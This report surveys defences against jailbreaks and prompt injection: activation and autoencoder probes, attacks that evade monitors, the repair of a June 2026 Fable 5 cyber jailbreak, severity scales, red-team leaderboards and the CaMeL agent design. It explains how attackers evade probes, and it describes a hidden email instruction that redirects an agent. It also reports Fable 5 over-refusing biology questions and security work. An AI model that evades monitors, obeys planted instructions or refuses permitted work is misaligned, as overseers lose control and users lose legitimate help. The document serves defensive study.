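An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the signal from a short passage is lost in a weighted average over a million tokens. The redesigned version calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of long attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

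The designers found the new version by thinking about how to combine scores and testing alternatives. They also gave the job to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. Measuring only error rates, it tried about 2,500 designs and produced a probe that did about as well as the human design.

The redesigned probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, and 42% of the requests that another model had rewritten to look natural. Kramár and colleagues call the rewriting test adaptive, but its final version rewrote each request only once and did not use the probe's responses. A real adaptive attacker would probably do better. The team says that its techniques do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

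Google nevertheless used the findings to put probes on public versions of Gemini. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks every prompt. When the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash check only the 8% of prompts the probe was least sure about, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone. With another setting, the combination still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Those error rates are highly uncertain, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

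Google's less encouraging results do not show that Anthropic understood its model better. Kramár and colleagues at Google used a single middle layer and only the user's prompts, while Anthropic's probe uses every layer and continues to score the reply. Anthropic's system also covers different subjects and faced different attacks.

### Do interpretable features make better probes?

Reading the thousands of weights in an ordinary probe doesn't show whether the probe has learned to detect harmful intent or a quirk of the training examples. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can build a probe from features that people can inspect.

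A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h from one layer, converts them into a longer list of features z, and then tries to rebuild the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is often 16 times as long as h, but training penalises active features, so all but a few entries are zero for any given token. Training also keeps the rebuilt activations ĥ close to h, so a sum of a few features approximates each activation pattern. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it, for example "mentions of living rooms".

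Many researchers hoped that a probe built on a few interpretable features would be better at detecting unfamiliar jailbreaks. If the model represents harmful intent as a combination of simple ideas such as danger and violence, a probe limited to those ideas should not learn accidental patterns in its training data.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, training on some jailbreaks and testing on others. They also added harmless prompts containing harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

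The ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and datasets. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets. The team had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

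Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. The lost information therefore mattered mainly for unfamiliar attacks, which worry defenders most. They could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn a concept the model uses or whether the model has no simple concept of harmful intent.

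Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoder features improve probing on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. For each task, they selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a probe to them. They then picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus the autoencoder probes. With plenty of good data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy on new data was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

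Autoencoder probes did not help when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes on eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance because the text was in another language. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a related weakness in classifiers for malicious prompts, and reported that sparse autoencoder features also pick up shortcuts that identify the dataset instead of the attack.

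Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in an online discussion that these experiments are not a fair test of autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier, because a classifier based on a few concepts will not necessarily generalise better than one based on many. He said that in a fair test of interpretation, someone would read the features' descriptions and choose which ones the probe should use. He also argued that an ordinary probe should not count as interpretability if engineers use it as a classifier without studying the direction it finds.

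Nanda, whose team ran the DeepMind test, replied that harmful intent is something a useful method should be able to find. A small gap would not have worried him, but a large one suggested that the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. He also said that he had lost confidence because of several failed applications, including this one.

A little evidence supports the approach Marks prefers. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight features included one for living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, based on their descriptions, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 for that task and by 0.052 for another. A third task seemed to need all eight features. These are small gains on a handful of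 tasks, and none of the tasks involved an attacker.

Interpretation was more useful for improving the training data. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts, they found one that responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. A probe trained on that data could have learned to treat every question as safe. Removing this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes helped the ordinary probe as much as the interpretable ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found that people can also find such flaws without an autoencoder, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest.

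### Using an autoencoder to disrupt attacks

Autoencoders can also change what the model does. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted one into a model so that later layers received the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of h. They left the model's weights unchanged and let white-box attackers optimise their attacks against the modified model.

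Across six models, the median success rate of GCG fell from 55% to 19%, and that of BEAST, another automated attack, fell from 19% to 10%. The largest reduction was about fivefold. The gains against attackers without white-box access were smaller and depended on how the researchers judged the replies. With one automatic judge, the average success rate was 23% before the change and 16% after it. With another, it was 45% before and 41% after, a difference that could be due to chance.

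No person or program used the meaning of the features. Saiyed and colleagues think the defence works because the autoencoder is a bottleneck that loses some of the detail an automated attack needs. Their other results fit this explanation. When they tried attacks designed for the unmodified Gemma 2 9B on versions with different autoencoders, 0.9% succeeded against the version with about 11 active features per token, compared with 21.2% against the one with about 310, which preserves more detail.

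The choice of layer mattered too. At layer 5, the autoencoder stopped nearly all of these attacks but weakened the model's own refusals, and the model answered 12.2% of plain harmful requests. At layer 35, 51.4% of the attacks succeeded, which suggests that later layers are a poor place for this defence. Running the search three times as long did not help attacks designed for the unmodified model, but it substantially helped those designed for the modified model. To find out whether interpretable features matter here, researchers would have to compare the autoencoder with an equally lossy bottleneck whose features are not interpretable.

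*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* selects particular features and adjusts them while the model runs. It used publicly available autoencoders that were not trained for safety, and still outperformed the alternatives it tested. Its main method for finding the features requires the original harmful request to appear word for word inside the jailbreak. The advantage remained in tests where the attack rewrote the request, which makes this the most encouraging result for autoencoders as a defence. However, the method picks features by comparing activations, so an engineer could use it without knowing what the features mean.

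A detector can also be based on an account of what jailbreaks do inside a model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) identified attention heads that still represent harm after an attack has suppressed the refusal. A detector using these heads needed no training and was competitive with other methods across ten datasets. Knowledge of the model's internals replaced training examples, which would be useful for a new type of harm with few examples. The benefit is smaller for subjects where companies can generate tens of thousands of examples, because there the detector would only match an ordinary one.

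### Attackers who cannot see the activations

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that activation monitors, including ones built on sparse autoencoders, lost most of their ability to detect attackers who optimised against them using the model's weights or the monitor's scores. However, evading the monitors made the model worse at writing database code, a hard task. The monitors' failure rules out any general claim that harmful behaviour must leave a trace that a probe can find. The implications are less clear for a company that keeps its model's weights private.

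Anyone who downloads an open model can delete its probe, so white-box attacks matter more if someone steals both the weights and the probe of a closed model. An ordinary user of a closed service sees only whether the system has blocked a reply, which gives an attacker much less guidance than a score that rises or falls with each change to a prompt. Anthropic's paid attackers had roughly the same limited information when they found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

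Attackers can use a probe's blocking decisions to find prompts that evade it. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe on a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts but blocked none of the attacks aimed at it, because the attacker could check every candidate prompt against the probe and keep only those that passed. The attacker also had the model's output probabilities, which a company can withhold. Users of a closed service can still check a prompt by submitting it and seeing whether the service blocks it. However, each check takes a query, and a series of blocked queries about nerve agents may lead the company to close the account.

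An attacker might also develop attacks on an open model and use them on another model. When Saiyed and colleagues tried attacks designed for one undefended open model on another, the median success rate was 9% for GCG and 15% for BEAST. Those attacks only had to jailbreak the model. An attack on a closed system with a probe would also have to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless, and the attacker would have to achieve this without ever having seen the model's activations. That is probably harder, but none of these studies measured how much harder.

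Interpretable features would not obviously change this. An attacker with access to an interpretable monitor can optimise against it in the same way, and may find its few features easier to avoid than a signal spread over every layer. The multi-layer monitor that replaced JBShield suggests that a more promising use of internal knowledge is to monitor something the attack must disturb to work. Anthropic and Google did not choose their probes' signals for that reason. For now, the privacy of the weights, the second classifier and the limits on repeated attempts provide much of the protection for those probes.

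## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 and its repair

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a jailbreak of its newly released model, Claude Fable 5, while a US government order kept the model offline. The company had a fix within three weeks. Its published account describes what the jailbreak obtained and what now blocks it, but does not explain why the jailbreak worked.

### Release, suspension and return

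On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using either version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

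The directive came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter did not give details of its concern, so most public information about the government's reasoning comes from the company it restricted. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* also attributes the directive to national security concerns about the model's cybersecurity abilities. The concern is understandable, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities, and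 officials had just heard of a way to bypass them.

Anthropic answered that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Before the launch, American and British government teams and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

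The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results were harmless. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because someone who can get a model to find easy flaws may also be able to get it to find hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but Anthropic describes reproducing the reported results, not using the technique on harder targets. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

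### The repair

Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, which it does in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the system sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the few replies that still get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so nobody outside the company can tell how far the classifier has learned to recognise the technique rather than block more requests of every kind. The 99% figure covers the technique as Amazon reported it, not attacks adapted to the repair.

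The extra caution may have got in programmers' way. In September the developers of Ruby on Rails, a widely used set of tools for building websites, tested AI models on programming tasks and reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, "does security work now" (Ruby on Rails, 2026). This suggests that Fable 5 had often refused such work.

Anthropic could train this classifier, like its earlier text classifiers, without knowing how the prompts led Fable 5 to comply or why the first classifier missed them. Anthropic does not say whether the retrained classifier reads text, activations or both. As the previous section described, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards reportedly screen activations before a classifier makes the final decision, so the system may have used signals from inside the model throughout. It is unclear which of the two stages missed the jailbreak, whether Anthropic changed one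 or both, and whether anyone examined the model's internals to find out. The case shows that a company can repair a jailbreak quickly without publishing a mechanistic explanation. The engineers may have had one, but nothing they describe would have needed it.

### The safety margin

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In another post after the model returned, Anthropic listed the four kinds of request it wants the classifiers to distinguish.

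| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
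| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

A classifier can't always tell the second kind from the third. When someone asks the model to look for flaws in a program, whether the answer is dangerous depends on how hard the flaws are to find, which the classifier can't tell from the request. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

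A simplified example shows how the margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 for safe to 1 for dangerous, and blocks scores above a threshold t. The most dangerous requests score at least h, and a jailbreak can lower a request's score by at most d. The classifier still blocks every one of the most dangerous requests as long as

t < h − d

If h is 0.9 and d is 0.3, a disguised request for ransomware scores at least 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 can let it through, but a threshold of 0.5 stops it. The same jailbreak still gets a request past the lower threshold if it reduces the score from 0.7 to 0.4, but that request was less dangerous to begin with. The lower threshold also makes the classifier block an innocent question that happens to score 0.55.

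For this calculation, the designer needs to estimate only how far scores can fall, not why the jailbreak lowers them. An engineer can similarly build a bridge to carry several times its expected load without knowing which lorries will cross it. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only into the margin, or at most slightly beyond it.

The weak point is d, because nobody has established how far the best possible jailbreak could lower a classifier's score, whereas engineers can weigh lorries. Attackers also search for the prompts that lower the score most. A universal jailbreak would lower the scores of a whole class of dangerous requests enough to cross the margin. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and it expects attackers to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore also keeps customers' data for 30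 days to look for successful attacks that the classifiers missed.

Anthropic used an even larger margin in biology, blocking almost all questions when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail with help from outside experts, used those rules to generate new training data, and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

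Better rules therefore let Anthropic narrow the margin, again without any reported study of the model's internals. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no attack success rate before or after the change. The narrower margin may have made jailbreaks easier.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the dispute in June was about severity, and the government and Anthropic had no common scale for rating what Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic has since proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

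The level depends on the sum of scores on four axes. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth measures how many different targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so an already public technique gets the full score.

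A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same today is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

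If Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are right, the same rule would put the technique in Amazon's report at or near zero. The scale therefore incorporates the argument Anthropic made against the directive, but a government might reasonably care more about what a technique could lead to than about its first results. The proposal partly allows for this, since people can raise a score above the calculated level, for instance when a jailbreak can't be blocked quickly, but can never lower it.

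Because the scale measures capability gain against other available models, a jailbreak of a well-defended model becomes less severe if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the jailbreak and the defence are unchanged. This is correct as a measure of added risk, but it makes the scale a poor measure of how well a defence works.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the system as grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to Anthropic's first three axes.

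### How this differs from patching software

Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by how easily attackers can exploit them and how much damage follows. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also compares the jailbreak scale with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC, a procedure for deciding how urgently an organisation should respond. Software engineers found they needed EPSS and SSVC because a severity score alone is a poor guide to what to fix first.

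Log4Shell has a CVSS base score of 10, and that score has not fallen as scanners have become able to detect the flaw, because a server that still has it is as exposed as before. The jailbreak scale works differently because it measures what an attacker gains, not how exposed a system is. CVSS is also designed for attacks that damage the system with the flaw, by stealing its data or stopping it from working, whereas a jailbroken model still works and the harm falls on other people.

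The repairs also differ. A programmer who patches a buffer overflow corrects the code that caused it. Anthropic describes changing only a classifier that guards Fable 5, so the model itself would presumably still comply if the prompt reached it. The nearest equivalent in software is a firewall rule that blocks a known attack but leaves the underlying flaw in place. Such rules are quick to write, but they tend to miss variations of the attack and block some legitimate traffic.

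The new classifier protected every user at once because Fable 5 runs only on servers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. Most software companies lack this advantage, since many of their users install patches late or never. A company that lets people download a model cannot add a filter to their copies, but it can train the next version against known attacks. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek had not done this for a public jailbreak of its previous model.

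Software companies also have established ways for outsiders to report flaws, usually with an understood deadline for a fix. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Even testers with good contacts find that AI companies dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in changing it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

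### How Fable 5 compared with other models

FAR.AI attacked the repaired Fable 5 and three rivals in July. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) say they built their attacks by combining 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Each combination had to pass two small tests before they tried it on 72 harmful requests on a subject such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it obtained harmful help with at least three quarters of the requests.

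| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. If a fraction p of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the true rate for the two strongest models is probably below 0.3%. The observed rate was 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 77% for the expert's combinations.

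The gap is far too large to come from sampling or grading errors. The automatic graders missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample checked by people, but they did so at similar rates for the two weaker models and rarely counted a failure as a success. F5 (2026), a security vendor, also put Fable 5 at the top of its August table and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

The zeros are harder to interpret for Fable 5. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's replies. They also ran the test in mid-July, three weeks before Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. Fable 5 was then blocking almost all biology questions, and the cost of finding a jailbreak doesn't account for harmless questions refused. Nor does the result show that June's repair made a difference, since the same tests found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8, an older Claude model with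 a smaller safety margin.

Gray Swan, the company that sells circuit-breaker models, publishes a different measure in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the estimated chance that a single attempt obtains forbidden help. Among models released in November 2026, the rate for biological weapons was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. One success on one request is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates are compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak in an earlier GPT model.

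Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the latest, from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants succeeded even once. The average participant made over 1,200 attempts, and if every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. Either a minority made most of the attempts or skill matters a great deal, and probably both are true. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

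On December 1 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four of its five tests are public, and the fifth uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids most disputes about what models should refuse but leaves out the ambiguous requests that caused Anthropic the most trouble. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, and downloadable models without safety classifiers. Leaving out the classifiers is realistic because an attacker can do the same, but it means that a difference between a closed model and a downloadable one may come from the classifiers and not from the models.

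All these measurements can also go out of date while a model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to 542 expert-written biology prompts. Most models hardly changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

### Do published safeguards explain the gap?

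*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the gap between models to uneven use of published defences. To close it, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning and its activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. They expect activation monitors to be harder to evade than text filters in many cases, because they monitor the model's own processing of its answer. Their experiment measured only complete systems, so it does not test this.

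GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts developers' current practices into five kinds: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating it before release. Activation monitors use a signal from inside the model, but none of the five kinds depends on a mechanistic explanation. If differences in these practices account for the gap between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, the gap is not due to differences in mechanistic understanding.

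One detail of FAR.AI's results fits this view. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects. We would expect this pattern if xAI had strengthened only Grok's biology safeguards. A deeper improvement in the model's ability to recognise harm should also have improved its results in chemistry.

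Google's results show that a published safeguard is not enough. Its researchers had described their activation probes in detail and deployed them in public versions of Gemini, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a modest cost. The probes may not have covered that version or those subjects, or Google may have set them to block very little. How strictly a company uses a safeguard probably matters as much as whether it has one. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5, and accepted many complaints about refusals.

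Only two of the four companies in the main comparison did well, and they may differ from the others in many ways. Only the companies can remove the layers of a closed system one at a time to find out which matter.

### After the repair

When Fable 5 returned, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for it, and FAR.AI's tests in July did not find one. But attackers can obtain a lot without one. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four and obtained a workable plan for a serious attack from each in under 12 hours. Two plans involved explosives and two involved physical attacks on the electricity grid. The tests most likely took place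 before Fable 5's release, and the office's summary does not match results to companies. But a classifier trained on cyberattacks or biological weapons is unlikely to catch a plan to attack the grid with firearms, so a model can score very well on FAR.AI's leaderboard and still fail a test like this.

Anthropic's policy has become more cautious since June. It released Fable 5 with wide margins because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while its classifiers improved. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would hold back new frontier models from the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

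## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived agent can do

Refusal training, filters and probes all aim to stop attacks from working. CaMeL is a design for AI agents that limits what an attacker can gain, on the assumption that some attacks will fool the model. An agent is a language model with tools, which are functions it can call to read a mailbox, search files or make a payment. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) to protect agents against prompt injection. Their approach resembles the one programmers used to fix an older problem with databases.

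### How programmers fixed SQL injection

SQL is the language that programs use to query most databases. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by typing a customer's name. The simplest code joins the name to the rest of the query:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

If someone types Ann, the database returns the orders whose customer is 'Ann'. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends, but people can type quotation marks too. If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the condition becomes `customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. This is true for every row, so the site shows everyone's orders.

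A filter could look for suspicious names, but it would have to anticipate every trick and would cause trouble for customers called O'Brien. A parameterised query removes the flaw:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
run(query, [name])
```

The database works out the structure of the query before it receives the name. It then compares the name with the customer column, whatever characters the name contains. Given the same attack, the database now searches for a customer called `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds no match.

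To use this fix, a programmer only has to know that the database accepts queries and values separately, not how it stores rows or plans a search. The fix also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, because no value can change the structure of the query. But it does not check that the value is right, so anyone who types Ben still gets Ben's orders unless the shop separately checks who is asking.

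A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing forces it to treat the email only as data. CaMeL therefore separates commands from data in software outside the model.

### How CaMeL works

An ordinary agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next tool. After a few rounds, its choices depend partly on text that strangers wrote. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide this work between two models. One model plans, the other reads untrusted text, and an interpreter carries out the plan.

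Suppose a user writes, "Send Priya the document she asked for in her last email." The planner sees only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program, which in simplified form might be:

```
email = last_email(sender="Priya")
title = ask_reader("Which document does this email request?", email)
address = ask_reader("Where should the document go?", email)
document = find_file(title)
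send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the second model, which can read the email and return an answer but has no tools. The planner never receives the email or the answers. It writes the word `address` in the last line before the address itself is available.

Now suppose Priya's email quotes a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction to send the document to the stranger's address. An ordinary agent that is deceived might do this and also forward the whole mailbox. In CaMeL, the reader may also be deceived and return the stranger's address, but it cannot forward the mailbox, because it has no tools and the program contains no such step.

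That still leaves the wrong address. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and passes these records on to anything computed from that value. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out a version of this bookkeeping for a similar system at Microsoft. When the system combines x and y, the possible writers of the result are those of either, and its permitted readers are those of both:

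writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dan may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both files.

The interpreter checks a policy before every tool call. Here, the policy might be that an email can go only to people who may read everything in it. The user and Priya may read the document but the stranger may not, so the interpreter refuses to send it to the stranger. The check doesn't depend on whether the email looked suspicious.

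The stranger can still do some damage because, as with a parameterised query, the structure is safe but the values can be wrong. If the reader returns the wrong title, Priya may receive a different document that she is allowed to see. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the stranger could have changed what the summary said.

### What the design guarantees

Let u be the user's request and d the untrusted data. An ordinary agent's model M chooses each action from both, so the action is M(u, d). CaMeL's planner first writes a program π = M(u), and the interpreter then runs π on d. For every possible d,

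actions(π, d) ∈ paths(π)

where paths(π) contains every sequence of tool calls that the program allows. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a new one. CaMeL also promises that every tool call will satisfy the policies.

These guarantees hold even if an attacker completely controls the reader's answers, so engineers do not need to explain how the model works, or even estimate how often attackers can fool it. The guarantees do require a trustworthy user request and tool descriptions, correct records attached to data, policies that forbid the harmful actions, and an interpreter that tracks and checks everything properly.

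The last assumption is not entirely safe. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that secret information could escape CaMeL's tracking both within the programs CaMeL runs and through the ordinary code that retries failed programs. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers call such a proof an important direction for further work.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that secrets cannot influence public outputs in any program written in it. The proof does not cover what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes. Like the seL4 proof, it is about software with exact rules. It treats the language model only as a random source of text, so it doesn't require understanding why the model writes what it does.

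### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, and its attacks plant instructions in the data the agent reads during those tasks.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results with its own measurements of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, includes a separate run of CaMeL on the full benchmark. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks.

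| Test | Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

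CaMeL stopped almost all attacks but left many tasks unfinished. The size of this loss is uncertain because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published figures, and the *SecureClaw* run used an adapted version of the released code. When the data included attacks, the undefended agent completed 50.0% of its tasks and CaMeL completed 54.5%, so someone who expects frequent attacks may lose no completed tasks by using CaMeL. CaMeL also needs more computation. Its designers report a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

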